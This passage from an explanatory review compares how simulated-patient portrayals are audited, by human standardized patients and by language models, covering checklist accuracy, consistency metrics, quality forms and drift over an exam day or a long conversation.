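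Using the same items for every case lets the exam's organizers track the quality of portrayals across a dozen stations and several years, even though the case scripts differ. But an average over 20 general items can hide a serious fault. A performer who scores +2 on 19 items and −1 on the other averages 1.85, while one who scores +1 on every item averages 1. If the fault behind the −1 misleads candidates, the first performer has harmed the exam more, despite the higher average.

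Wind and colleagues published the Maastricht Assessment of Simulated Patients in 2004. They based it on interviews about what makes an SP's performance good or poor, according to *A study on the standard setting, validity, and reliability* (Gonullu, Dogan and colleagues, 2023). The two main qualities to come out of the interviews were authenticity and the feedback that SPs give students after the encounter. Feedback is unrelated to staying in role, but it makes sense on a form from Maastricht, where about 85% of SP work is for teaching and 15% for high-stakes exams.

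Gonullu and colleagues wanted something shorter that students could fill in right after meeting an SP. Their scale has nine items, each scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Three concern the portrayal:

- the SP plays the role realistically
- the role is understandable
- the answers fit the questions

The other six items concern feedback, such as whether it is kind and includes specific examples from the interview. The item closest to a disclosure rule, on whether the SP avoids giving unnecessary information, was in the first draft, but expert reviewers removed it.

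To set a pass mark, seven educators estimated what a barely acceptable SP would score on each item. Gonullu and colleagues report a pass mark of 24.11 out of 45, which seems to be an arithmetic error. They describe averaging the educators' estimates for each item and adding up the averages, but the nine item averages in their table add up to 31. The 24.11 comes from adding up each educator's average instead, so it would have been higher with more educators.

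Even with a corrected pass mark, high marks on some items could hide low marks on others, a problem Gonullu and colleagues point out themselves. An SP who earned 5 on all six feedback items and 1 on all three portrayal items would total 33 and pass under either pass mark. They advise checking each item as well as the total, and say the scale does not suit OSCEs in which students get no spoken feedback.

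Students also don't have the script, so they can tell whether an answer fits their question but not whether it matches the script. They could give full marks on all three portrayal items to a model that invented a plausible history for the hairdresser.

### Three consistency metrics for models

Researchers who use language models to imitate people need to check many conversations, and they often have another model do it. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three metrics for simulated patients, students and chat partners, and later uses them as training signals. For each metric, an LLM judge compares a piece of text *y* with a reference *x* and returns *J*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if they are not.

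**Prompt-to-line consistency** compares each reply with the persona specification. If *P* is the prompt and the model gives *T* replies, *r*(1) to *r*(*T*), the score is the average of *J*(*P*, *r*(*t*)) over all the replies, where *J* rates one reply against the prompt. A patient whose prompt describes depression would lose marks for turning cheerful after one exchange.

**Line-to-line consistency** compares each reply with the model's own earlier replies. Each reply after the first scores 1 if the judge finds it consistent with every earlier reply and 0 otherwise. The metric is the average of these *T* − 1 scores.

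**Question-answer consistency** compares what the conversation implies about the character with what the prompt implies. A model writes *K* questions about the persona, with reference answers taken from the prompt. After each of the *T* turns, a model answers the same questions from the conversation so far. The score is the share of all *T* × *K* answers that match the reference answers. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a patient with social anxiety who begins to speak warmly of large gatherings. Even if no two of her lines contradict each other, the answer to a question about how she feels in crowds has changed.

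The hairdresser's conversation shows that the same mistakes can lower one of these metrics without affecting another. Her replies in turns 3 and 7 contradict the prompt, so her prompt-to-line score is 8 out of 10, or 7 out of 10 if the judge also counts the early disclosure in turn 2. But none of her replies conflicts with an earlier one, so her line-to-line score is 9 out of 9.

Now suppose that in turn 9 she says, correctly, that no cream has helped this time. The judge would still mark turn 3 as wrong when comparing each line with the prompt. When comparing lines with each other, it would mark down turn 9, where the contradiction appears, even though that reply is accurate. A low line-to-line score shows that two replies disagree, but finding out which one is wrong requires checking the prompt.

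Another difference is that Tamblyn's percentage counts features, while Abdulhai and colleagues' prompt-to-line consistency counts replies. The hairdresser's thanks and goodbye contain no facts from the blueprint, but they raise her score because they do not contradict it. More pleasantries would raise the score further, and a reply with three errors would lower it no more than a reply with one. A patient who answered every question with "I'm not sure" might never contradict her prompt, but a rater using Tamblyn's form could mark each evasion as an incorrect answer.

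Question-answer consistency has the same problem with unasked items. Suppose the four questions are about the length of the flare-up, the friend's steroid cream, childhood eczema and gloves. After turn 1, a correctly played hairdresser has revealed only the first. If the model that answers the questions replies "unknown" to the other three, and the judge counts this as a mismatch, she scores one out of four even though she followed her disclosure rules. The definition has no equivalent of Tamblyn's subtraction. This matters less for a persona with nothing to hide, but for a patient in an exam, the calculation should leave out questions that the conversation has not yet reached.

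### A quality form for simulated patients

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, took a different approach to patients played by a language model. Their system turns psychiatric case records into characters. Psychology experts interview these patients by text and then fill in the Mental Health Simulated Patient Quality Form, which the researchers developed with such experts. It has eight ratings from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent):

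- fidelity to the source case
- clinical coherence, including the timing of symptoms
- coherence and richness of the character
- patient-like communication
- realistic emotion and behavior
- realistic disclosure, uncertainty and insight
- natural responses to the interviewer
- cultural and social authenticity

The quality score is the average of these eight ratings. A ninth rating, for how convincingly the simulation portrays a real patient overall, is not included in the average. The expert also uses five yes-or-no flags to mark whether the simulation contradicts the source case, adds unsupported clinical information, reveals too much or shows too much insight, sounds artificial or like a clinician or assistant, or portrays a culture implausibly or as a stereotype.

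The flags reveal failures that the average can hide. A patient who scored 1 for fidelity and 5 for everything else would still average 4.5, but the contradiction flag would show that something had gone wrong. The hairdresser would probably set off three flags, for the steroid cream, the allergy tablets and the eczema. Her disturbed sleep, which the checklist had no item for, might also count as unsupported information.

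Mohammadi and colleagues also have the materials for a much finer check. Each of their patients has a ledger that assigns every fact one of four disclosure levels: the patient may volunteer it, mention it when the topic comes up, give it only in reply to a direct question, or hold it back at first because it is sensitive. The ledgers for 212 patients hold 2,480 facts, of which the patients may volunteer only 404. Each ledger is close to a case blueprint, and a rater could score every fact in it by Tamblyn's method. The form instead covers disclosure with one flag and one rating, which also covers uncertainty and insight. This is quicker, but the prompt writer cannot tell from a rating of 3 which fact came out too soon. The form also has not undergone psychometric validation, which would test whether its ratings are reliable and measure what they should.

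The table sets out what each instrument compares.

| Instrument | What it assesses | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Tamblyn's checklist | Each feature of the case | The blueprint, based on a real patient |
| FAIR OSCE | The performer's observable behavior | General criteria for a good portrayal |
| Maastricht assessment | Authenticity and feedback | Qualities that interviewees valued in an SP |
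| Student scale | Portrayal and feedback | The student's own idea of a good SP |
| Prompt-to-line | Each reply | The persona specification |
| Line-to-line | Each reply | The model's earlier replies |
| Question-answer | Answers that the conversation implies | Answers that the specification implies |
| Quality form | The whole conversation | The source case, and the expert's idea of a real patient |

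### Roles that don't fit on a list

Checklists work well for facts and disclosure rules because two people reading the same transcript can usually agree on whether the hairdresser mentioned gloves and whether the candidate had asked. Tone is harder to score. Tamblyn's checklists often reduce emotion to a single line such as "looks tired". In the checklist for a man with high blood pressure, one item covers both his reluctance to change his habits and his eventual agreement to try. The rater can mark that item only "correct" or "incorrect", whether the performer gives in at once or argues for ten minutes.

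More detailed descriptions help up to a point. The blueprint's four levels of embarrassment describe signs a rater can find in a transcript, such as repeated apologies and short answers. But a model can produce all the signs of an emotion without being convincing. For example, it might match the description of level 2 by apologizing for its hands in every reply, in the same words.

Values and judgment raise a different problem, because the right behavior depends on the situation. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be honest and kind, and a user asks its opinion of a poor short story. Many replies would be good, and two of them may have hardly a sentence in common. A checklist can rule out some replies, such as calling the story brilliant, but it cannot list everything a good reply must contain. A model could avoid all the forbidden replies and still show poor judgment.

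The default assistant character may not have an agreed blueprint. Faculty who disagreed about a feature of one of Tamblyn's cases could go back to the real patient, but an assistant has no original to consult, and users may reasonably want something other than the character its developer describes.

Testers can still measure portrayal consistency, because line-to-line comparison needs only the model's own replies. But they would have to adapt the measure for an assistant. The hairdresser has no good reason to change her account of the steroid cream, whereas an assistant should change its answer when a user points out a mistake. A judge that looks only for contradictions would mark the assistant down for this. The judge would also need to know what the user said in between and decide whether it justified the change.

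A more practical option is to write a short checklist for each situation the testers choose. For the short story, the checklist might require the assistant to name at least one real weakness and forbid it to insult the writer. Raters could then score the assistant much as they score the hairdresser, but the scores would apply only to those situations.

### The case for an overall rating

Alternatively, a knowledgeable person can read the whole conversation and give one rating. The hairdresser with the flat voice scores 100% on a checklist, but an experienced clinician would notice the problem within a minute. An overall rating also lets the rater consider how serious an error is. On the checklist, inventing a medicine lowers the hairdresser's score as much as misstating the length of her flare-up, although the medicine could change the treatment. A rater can also judge an assistant's character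 overall without a complete list of what it should do.

The main weakness of an overall rating is that a fluent performer can make mistakes the rater doesn't notice. "My friend's steroid cream is working" sounds natural, and a rater who did not know the blueprint would have no reason to object. This is a particular risk with language models, which usually write smoothly whether or not they have the facts right. An overall rating also gives the prompt writer little idea of what to change. If it falls from 4 to 3 between two versions of a prompt, the cause could be the new wording, a different rater or the same rater scoring more strictly.

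Breaking the rating into several questions may help less than it seems to. Gonullu and colleagues designed their student scale to cover four abilities, but a single underlying factor explained 59% of the variation across its nine items. SPs who act well may also give good feedback. Students may equally have formed one general impression of the SP and used it to answer every item, in which case each item is close to an overall rating.

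For a patient role such as the hairdresser, it makes sense to use both methods and keep the results separate, as Mohammadi and colleagues do with their ninth rating. The order also matters. Their experts appear to have seen the source case before rating the patient's quality, so a factual error could have made the patient seem less real to them than she had during the interview. A tester can avoid this by collecting the overall rating before opening the checklist.

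## How accurate human and model portrayals are

Tamblyn was the first to count SPs' mistakes systematically, more than twenty years after medical schools began using SPs. For the 1987 exam at Manitoba and Southern Illinois, raters scored 451 taped encounters against the case checklists. Forty-nine SPs played 15 cases and, on average, presented 90% of the assessed features correctly. Twenty-six SPs averaged at least 95%, including seven who made no mistakes, and seven others averaged below 75%.

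The perfect scores are somewhat uncertain because raters had only two usable tapes of one performer with a perfect score and three of another. Southern Illinois also found it impractical to film a random sample of students. Its tapes covered 21 of its 34 performers, so its results may not represent the whole group.

### Weak cases and weak performers

Six of the seven least accurate performers played either a patient with a sore throat or one with nerve damage from diabetes. The sore throat case has a short checklist, yet its three performers averaged 75%, 71% and 69% accuracy. The jaundice case has the longest checklist, and its performers averaged about 99%. The sore throat performers worked at two schools under different trainers, so the problem was probably the case rather than a particular performer, trainer or school. The case may include details that are easy to forget, such as the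 patient having had exactly one chill.

Two people at Southern Illinois trained together for the diabetes case, but one averaged 95% and the other 74%. Group training is supposed to prevent such gaps, but evidently it doesn't always do so.

### Systematic and random errors

Tamblyn classified the errors by looking at each feature of a case separately for each performer. Of the 812 combinations of performer and feature, 116 contained at least one error. In 38 of these (33%), the errors were systematic, meaning the performer got the feature wrong every time. In the other 78 (67%), they were random. Tamblyn's summary of the study gives the split as 40% and 60%, which doesn't match these counts.

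This way of counting understates how much systematic errors matter. Suppose fifteen candidates ask the hairdresser about gloves and fifteen ask about creams. If she is always wrong about gloves and wrong about creams a third of the time, Tamblyn's method counts one systematic error and one random error, but the candidates hear fifteen wrong answers about gloves and five about creams.

Tamblyn attributes systematic errors mainly to training. A performer who always gets a feature wrong has probably learned it wrongly or never learned it. Comparing performers can narrow down the cause. If only one performer makes the error, the trainer can correct that person. If everyone at one school makes it, the trainer probably taught the feature wrongly. If performers at both schools make it, the blueprint needs checking.

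Random errors need a different response. The performer has already shown that she can present the feature correctly, so teaching it to her again may not help much. The trainer needs to find out what was different about the encounters in which she got it wrong. The candidate may have worded the question unusually, or the performer may have been tired. Rehearsing with many versions of the same question would probably help more than rereading the script.

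The two schools' results fit this explanation. Manitoba's trainer and performers were all new to SP work in 1987, while the trainer at Southern Illinois had years of experience. The schools had errors in almost the same share of combinations (15% and 14%), but about two fifths of Manitoba's errors were systematic, compared with about one fifth at Southern Illinois. Experience may have changed the kind of mistake more than the number of features affected, although the uneven sample from Southern Illinois makes this uncertain.

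Performers at both schools had more trouble with physical signs and emotions than with the history. Tamblyn reports errors in signs and emotions on more than half of the occasions evaluated, but probably counted a sign or emotion as an error if a performer got it wrong at least once. It is unlikely that more than half of all individual presentations were wrong. Two cases, acute abdominal pain and a severe allergic reaction, supplied about two fifths of the signs and emotions that raters could assess, and performers averaged over 97% in both. For that to happen, performers in the remaining cases would have had to get nearly all their signs and emotions wrong. The checklists also contained only eight signs and 14 emotions among 250 items, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

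### Differences in facial expression

In a later Canadian audit, *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014) looked more closely at how SPs behave. They filmed four stations of the ten-station OSCE that Alberta uses to select foreign-trained doctors for residency posts. The exam has so many candidates that several SPs must play each patient in parallel. Sixteen SPs took part, four to a case, and the researchers chose six encounters for each, spread over the morning and afternoon. Two family physicians rated each required behavior "yes", "yes, but" or "not done", and a third settled disagreements.

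SPs who shared a case mostly sounded alike but often looked different. In one case, four SPs prepared by the same trainer played a woman worried about her father's memory. All four opened in a suitable tone of voice and cried on cue in every encounter. Three also had suitable facial expressions in five or six of the six encounters, but the fourth had them in none.

The differences were larger in the case of a young woman with an ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb). Baig and colleagues also filmed this case at a second location, where another trainer had prepared the SPs. All the SPs at both locations described the main complaint in a suitable tone every time. Only one of the six sets of encounters included a clearly swollen abdomen, and that SP showed it in all six of her encounters.

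Some of this variation may come from the filming. The physicians disagreed mainly when the sound or picture was poor or the SP was not facing the camera. A badly placed camera could make an SP look expressionless in encounter after encounter, and a rater could not tell this from a systematic error.

### Recomputing the Alberta scores

The overall accuracy figures that Baig and colleagues report, between 42% and 89%, are well below Tamblyn's average, but they do not measure accuracy because the checklists mix things an SP should do with things she should not. For example, one item records whether she gave information about her gynecological history before the candidate asked. A "yes" is a lapse, but Baig and colleagues count it as correct in their published totals.

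In the ectopic pregnancy case, three of the ten items describe lapses, so a faultless standardized patient (SP) would score only 42 out of 60. In the memory case, five of the nine items describe lapses, and a faultless SP would score 24 out of 54. The published percentages for the memory case divide by 48 instead of 54, so a faultless SP would get 50%. Three of the four SPs scored higher than that because they revealed facts they should have withheld.

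The scores in the table are recomputed from the individual items. Each required behavior the SP showed and each lapse she avoided earns credit. A "yes, but" counts as a yes, as it does in the published totals. The recomputed scores correct five published totals, in the chest pain and ectopic pregnancy cases, that do not match the items above them.

| Case | Published score of each SP | Published score a faultless SP would get | Recomputed score of each SP |
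|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 75%, 89%, 89%, 81% | 83% | 100%, 94%, 83%, 92% |
| Ectopic pregnancy, first location | 45%, 57%, 72%, 63% | 70% | 72%, 70%, 58%, 73% |
| Ectopic pregnancy, second location | 40%, 51% | 70% | 73%, 75% |
| Father's memory loss | 58%, 40%, 54%, 52% | 50% | 93%, 87%, 96%, 94% |
| Teenager asking for the contraceptive pill | 64%, 81%, 57%, 52% | 100% | 64%, 81%, 57%, 52% |

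The correction changes which portrayals score well. In the ectopic pregnancy case, the SP with the highest published score, 72%, has the lowest recomputed score, 58%. She volunteered facts about her complaint and her gynecological history in all six encounters, which raised her published score. Scores for the memory case rise from the lowest in the study to some of the highest.

The recomputed scores also have weaknesses. The SP who scored 100% on the chest pain case never earned more than "yes, but" for his tone of voice. His score drops to 42% if only an unqualified "yes" counts. In the memory case, more than half of the available points are for keeping quiet.

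The scale also has no rating for a subject the candidate never raised. Two of the SPs playing the teenager scored zero in every encounter on three items about her mother, her boyfriend and her social life. The SPs may have left this information out every time, or the candidates may not have asked about it. The item-by-item differences between SPs are therefore more useful than any overall percentage from this study.

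### Audits by the trainers themselves

Schnabel and colleagues analyzed the largest set of observations, 1,803 encounters from the five Swiss licensing exams held between 2016 and 2021 (the pandemic prevented one in 2020). Thirty-seven SP educators had scored the encounters with the FAIR OSCE checklist. In the detailed results for 2021, no item received "do not agree" in more than 5% of observations.

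Average scores also rose slightly from year to year. The year of the exam accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores (eta squared = 0.02), a small effect by the usual standards. With so many observations, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

Most of the observers were local educators, so they were often rating SPs whom they or their colleagues had trained. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any bias would apply at all five sites. That would help in comparing the sites but not in judging how good the portrayals were, because if every educator is a little generous, every site's score is too high. The educators might also have become more generous over the years, which would look the same as improving performances.

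The 5% figure is not an error rate like Tamblyn's either. FAIR OSCE's items are general, and two of its three ratings are favorable, so an SP who got one fact wrong might still earn "agree" for how she delivered information. The Swiss audits make it unlikely that many SPs performed badly, but the audits could easily miss the small, repeated mistakes that Tamblyn counted.

### How often model patients get facts wrong

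Researchers who simulate patients with language models have also begun to audit those simulations. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models work as general practitioners by having them treat simulated patients. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, plays the patients using real medical records. It also receives a persona, which might be impatient, distrustful, confused or bad at remembering past illnesses.

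Two senior physicians checked 32 complete conversations, half with a standard persona and half with a difficult one. They found the patient's clinical information consistent with the record in 96.9% of turns, and considered 93.8% of turns plausible for a real patient. The patient's behavior matched the persona in 87.5% of conversations.

The factual figure makes the portrayals look a little more accurate than they are. Chen and colleagues told the physicians to count a turn as consistent if it contained no clinical information, so every greeting raised the score. A per-turn rate also looks better than a per-conversation rate. If 3.1% of turns contain a factual error and the errors fall independently, a conversation with ten patient turns has about a 27% chance of containing at least one.

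A teaching system for medical students did better. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three clinical experts annotate all 2,350 patient messages from 207 practice and exam conversations. The experts found clear fidelity problems in about 0.68% of the messages, or roughly 16. Even if each of these was in a different conversation, more than 90% of the conversations had none.

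In most of these problems, the patient seems to have disclosed facts too early. The experts judged disclosure appropriate in 99.3% of messages and adherence to the script acceptable in at least 99.8%, although they hardly agreed on which messages departed from the script. The cases all concerned acute abdominal or digestive complaints, and the exams used only a few of them.

Both audits checked for wrong statements. Neither used a list of facts the patient should have given, so a patient who left out half of her answer might have passed. A rater using Tamblyn's checklist would be more likely to notice the omission.

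### A patient who seems too ill

Some roles require the right severity of symptoms as well as the right facts. *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (Bossio-Botero, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression, built to train the clinicians who rate symptoms in drug trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the patients' replies, and a speech program read them aloud. Each patient had a target score from 0 to 6 for each of ten symptoms, such as poor appetite or tension. Five experienced clinicians interviewed the same four patients and scored the symptoms without seeing the targets.

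The clinicians' scores differed from the targets by about half a point per symptom, usually upward. Their totals for the ten symptoms missed the targets by an average of 5.8 points out of 60. The error looks systematic, because the clinicians agreed closely with one another, with a reliability coefficient of 0.90 for the total, and scored all four patients as more severely ill than intended.

Bossio-Botero and colleagues suggest that the model may describe symptoms more vividly than a given score requires and so lead clinicians to round up. The clinicians might equally have been strict, and the study had no human standardized patients with the same targets to settle the question. It was also a small pilot of 20 interviews, and the company whose staff built the system paid for it.

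### Facts and manner

Human SPs seem to portray the facts of a case more accurately than the patient's manner. Tamblyn's performers had more trouble with signs and emotions than with the history, and Baig and colleagues' SPs differed more in their facial expressions than in their words. Students' opinions weakly support this. *Bridging Simulation and Practice in Medical History Taking* compares how well students think SPs perform with how well they think SPs should perform. Among preclinical students, the gap, as a proportion of the current rating, was 0.445 for realistic portrayal and 0.371 for an accurate history. More advanced students saw much smaller gaps, and for them credibility was not the weakest area.

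The evidence about models is mostly consistent, but two of Chen and colleagues' scores are hard to compare. Their patients scored higher for facts (96.9%) than for persona (87.5%), but the fact score is a percentage of turns and the persona score is a percentage of conversations. If about 27% of ten-turn conversations contain a factual error, the patients kept to their facts in only 73% of conversations, less often than they kept to their personas. Facts and realism are easier to compare because the physicians rated both by turn, and those scores differ by only three points.

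Comments from people who talked to model patients are more informative. One clinician in Bossio-Botero and colleagues' pilot found a patient factually consistent but at times inconsistent in behavior. Another thought a patient talked too much for someone so severely depressed. These complaints were isolated, since raters judged the dialogue and the coherence of the character favorably in 19 of the 20 interviews. The raters had already seen the target scores, however, which may have influenced their judgments.

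Medical students noticed something similar. For *MedEasy*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 students after each had completed two cases with a model patient. One called it "a very ideal patient", and another said that real patients do not answer every question so clearly. A third noticed that it sometimes used professional terms, although it had been prompted to use everyday language. One student pointed out that real patients may speak in dialect, let a relative answer, or withhold information.

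These accounts are better evidence about models than the earlier interviews by Gao and colleagues, in which students described patients who talk convincingly but feel different. Those students were mostly describing human SPs, and they made some of the same complaints, saying that some performers were too scripted, emotionally flat or too fluent in medical language. Human SPs, like models, can therefore be too articulate and cooperative.

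*MedEasy*'s design suggests why a model might keep to the facts of a case more easily than to the patient's manner. One program works out what the student is asking about and looks up the matching fact in the case record, so the model playing the patient only has to put that fact into words. There is no similar record of how a frightened or evasive person would phrase it.

A model patient that looks up facts can still contradict its case. A student using an early prototype heard the patient deny having high blood pressure, then found high blood pressure and a previous operation in the case's structured history. *A Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent Framework Emulating Standardized Patients* warns that invented details, such as a job and a lifestyle, make a patient more realistic but may make its answers less correct.

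Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, tested simulated patients whose role consists almost entirely of manner. Each patient has a cognitive impairment in one of five areas, such as memory, attention or social understanding, and must show it in how he talks about his day. After ten turns, evaluators read the conversation and either named up to two impairments or marked the patient as healthy. Picking two of the six options at random would include the right one a third of the time.

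When GPT-5 played the patient from a prompt, human evaluators recognized the assigned impairment in 58% to 70% of conversations, depending on how the researchers wrote the prompt and who did the interviewing. In 36% to 48% of conversations, they also saw an impairment that nobody had assigned. They recognized 94% to 95% of healthy patients as healthy. Prompting GPT-5 to portray an impairment usually made the patient seem impaired, but often not in the intended way.

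Zhang and colleagues' own system, StsPatient, changes the model's internal activity instead of relying on the prompt. The researchers compare the model's activity on impaired and healthy dialogue, then add the difference to its activity as it writes. They do this for a random share of the words, and a larger share produces a more severe impairment. With this method, a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, showed the right impairment in 82% to 84% of conversations.

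Although recognition improved, authenticity hardly did. StsPatient averaged about 3.95 out of 5 for realism, while the best of the GPT-5 patients scored between 3.8 and 3.9. The evaluators were volunteers from the researchers' own group and academic colleagues, who judged text alone. Clinicians who could hear the patient's pauses might have reached different conclusions.

These studies suggest that models, like human SPs, portray facts better than manner, but that models' errors in manner are more uniform. In Alberta, one SP's facial expression was wrong while her colleagues' were right, so a candidate's experience depended on which SP she met. Most complaints about model patients are that they are too clear, fluent and cooperative. If this tendency comes from the model itself, every patient it plays will probably share it, and evaluators will not find it by comparing those patients with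 one another.

### Human and model percentages

The researchers arrived at their figures in very different ways, as the table shows, so the models' 97% and 99% against Tamblyn's 90% for people do not necessarily show that the models are more accurate.

| Audit | Performers | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamblyn, 1987 exam | People | Assessed features of the case presented correctly | 90% |
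| Baig and colleagues, recomputed | People | Required behaviors shown and lapses avoided | 52% to 100%, depending on the SP |
| Schnabel and colleagues | People | General criteria for a good portrayal | "Do not agree" in no more than 5% of observations for any item |
| Chen and colleagues | Model | Turns with no contradictory or unsupported clinical information | 96.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Model | Messages with no clear fidelity problem | About 99.3% |
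| Bossio-Botero and colleagues | Model | Average distance from the intended severity of a symptom | 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models | Conversations in which human evaluators recognized the assigned impairment | 58% to 70% with prompted GPT-5, 82% to 84% with StsPatient |

As with prompt-to-line consistency, counting replies instead of features can raise a score. An SP who gets two of eight assessed features wrong scores 75% by Tamblyn's method. If those mistakes occur in two of her 20 replies, she scores 90% by Chen and colleagues' method.

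This doesn't explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues' experts found about 16 faulty messages in 207 conversations. Even if each conversation had touched on only five features of the case and each faulty message had gotten one of them wrong, the error rate would be about 1.5%, far below the 10% in Tamblyn's study.

The choice of cases could explain much of the rest. Yang and colleagues used only abdominal and digestive complaints, and Tamblyn's performers averaged 98% when they played a patient with acute abdominal pain. Their overall average of 90% also includes the sore throat and diabetes cases, and the model audit had no similar cases.

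The human SPs also had more chances to make mistakes, because they had to wince when a student pressed the abdomen, look tired and keep a suitable expression for the whole encounter. Text-only patients have none of these tasks. In *MedEasy*, a student examines the patient by clicking on a part of the body and reading the finding. Text-only patients therefore avoid the parts of the role in which people made the most mistakes.

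The conversations also differed. Tamblyn's SPs met medical students, while Chen and colleagues' patients talked to other language models, which may ask clearer questions than students do. Some of the model figures will date quickly, because GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were no longer leading models by 2026 and a newer model with the same prompt might make fewer mistakes.

None of these audits tested people and models under the same conditions. To do that, researchers would have to give both the same blueprint and have the same candidates question them. They would then have to transcribe the human SPs' answers so that raters could score all the transcripts blind, using a checklist that also counts omissions. This comparison could show whether people or models get the words right more often, but it would leave out facial expressions and physical signs.

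## Measuring drift over an exam day and over a conversation

An average accuracy score does not show when the mistakes happened. Suppose an SP playing the hairdresser gets every feature right before lunch and 80% of them after it. She averages 90%, the same as a colleague who gets 90% right all day, but her afternoon candidates face a less accurate version of the case than her morning ones. This is drift, a directional change in a portrayal over time. Auditors need to know when each encounter took place and compare early ones with late ones to distinguish drift from random variation.

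### Sampling an exam day

Baig and colleagues chose their six encounters per SP with this in mind, taking the first, middle and last of the morning and of the afternoon. Scoring six recordings takes much less work than scoring a full day's, and the spacing can suggest why accuracy changes. If accuracy falls during the morning, recovers after lunch and falls again, the performer is probably getting tired. If it falls all day despite the lunch break, she may be settling into a wrong habit. If only the first encounter is poor, she may need time to get into the role.

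The raters should not know the order of the recordings. A rater who expects performers to tire may see tiredness in any recording marked "last". If raters watch the day in order and become stricter as they go (rater drift), a steady performer would also seem to get worse. Tamblyn copied the encounters for each case onto one tape in random order, so that any change in the rater would affect early and late encounters alike. Baig and colleagues do not mention a similar step.

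Candidates can also differ over the day. If the weakest ones all came last, they might ask vaguer questions and get vaguer answers. Tamblyn's random choice of students made this less likely, but it also meant performers were not recorded at fixed times, so Tamblyn grouped the encounters by how many the performer had already done that day.

### Conflicting results from two exams

Performers in Manitoba's 1988 exam did up to ten encounters a day. Their accuracy on the history did not depend on how many encounters they had already done, but the accuracy of their physical signs fell from 88% in the first three encounters to 76% in the next three and 73% in the rest. Their portrayal of emotion was least accurate in the first three encounters, at 87%, most accurate in the next three, and slightly less accurate after that. Tamblyn suggested that performers found it hard to get into the role at first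 and grew tired later.

Accuracy seemed to depend on time since training only for emotion, where it was 93% in the first week and 86% in the second. It held steady for history and physical signs.

Short summaries of these results can mislead. Tamblyn reports in the abstract that more encounters in a day made both signs and emotion less accurate, but leaves out that emotion was also less accurate at the start of the day. Baig and colleagues cite the thesis as showing that overall accuracy was worst at the beginning of the day and best in the middle, but that was true only of emotion. Overall accuracy stayed at about 93% to 94% all day because most of the features were facts from the patient's history.

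The effects were also small. The number of earlier encounters explained 2.1% of the variation in accuracy for signs and 3.4% for emotion, and the week explained 3.7% for emotion. The exam included few physical signs, nearly half of them in the paralyzed patient's case, so the fall from 88% to 73% may reflect a few performers rather than performers in general.

Baig and colleagues found no effect of time in any of their four cases. Their SPs had all worked in a high-stakes exam before, which may have made them steadier than Manitoba's, many of whom were new to the work. But the study was too small to rule out a decline like Manitoba's. An auditor would need roughly 110 encounters from each end of the day to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 88% to 73% on a single yes-or-no feature. Baig and colleagues had 18 from the start of the morning and 18 from the end of the afternoon, spread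 over four cases with different features.

Their published counts also omit the order of the encounters. One SP in the chest pain case had suitable facial expressions in three of his six encounters. If those were the three morning encounters, he drifted, but if they were scattered through the day, his errors may have been random. Baig and colleagues conclude that changes in portrayal over the day probably did not affect candidates' scores, but they had no access to the scores.

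Both audits found that what SPs say changes little over a day. Whether their signs and expressions change is still unknown, and finding out would take many more recordings of each performer.

### When only the scores move

Looking for drift in candidates' scores takes less time than rating recordings, because exam organizers already have the scores. Baig and colleagues cite a 2004 study by McKinley and Boulet, which found that average scores on some cases in a large exam changed over time. To check for such changes, organizers can keep a bank of the average scores that candidates earn with each combination of case and SP, treat those averages as fixed estimates of difficulty, and compare later candidates' results with them.

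A change like this shows that something moved, but not what. Suppose candidates average 70% on the hairdresser's case in spring and 62% in autumn. There are at least three possible explanations, and each needs a different check:

- The performer may have begun to answer vaguely when candidates ask about gloves. Scoring spring and autumn recordings against the checklist would reveal this.
- The examiner may have become stricter. Someone could ask the examiner to mark the spring recordings again, mixed in with the autumn ones.
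- The autumn candidates may be weaker. In that case, they should also do worse on other cases.

A steady average score doesn't prove that the portrayal is steady either. If the performer starts mentioning her childhood eczema without being asked while the examiner becomes stricter, the two changes may cancel out.

People who test models can rule out the third explanation by asking a model exactly the same questions at every point they want to compare. This is hardly possible with a human SP, who would notice that she had heard the questions before.

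### Asking the same question at different points

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for measuring drift in language models. Two chatbots, each with its own instructions, talk to each other for eight rounds. To check whether one of them still follows its instructions at a given round, the researchers replace its partner's latest message with a fixed probe question and score the reply. A short program can do the scoring, so the method needs no human raters or LLM judge. If the instructions are to speak French, for example, the program estimates the probability that the reply is in French.

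LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, drifted significantly within the eight rounds, according to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Many consultations last longer than eight rounds, so the result suggested that testers could not assume a model would stay in role even for one OSCE station.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistent Personas?* that when two chatbots talk to each other, the tester can't tell whether the length of the conversation or the influence of the other chatbot caused a change. They therefore wrote or collected all the user's messages in advance and gave every model the same ones.

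The researchers tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, in eight fictional roles such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character, asking questions such as what its favorite book was. In others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers ran every conversation twice, with the questions in a different order, so that an awkward run of questions would not be mistaken for drift.

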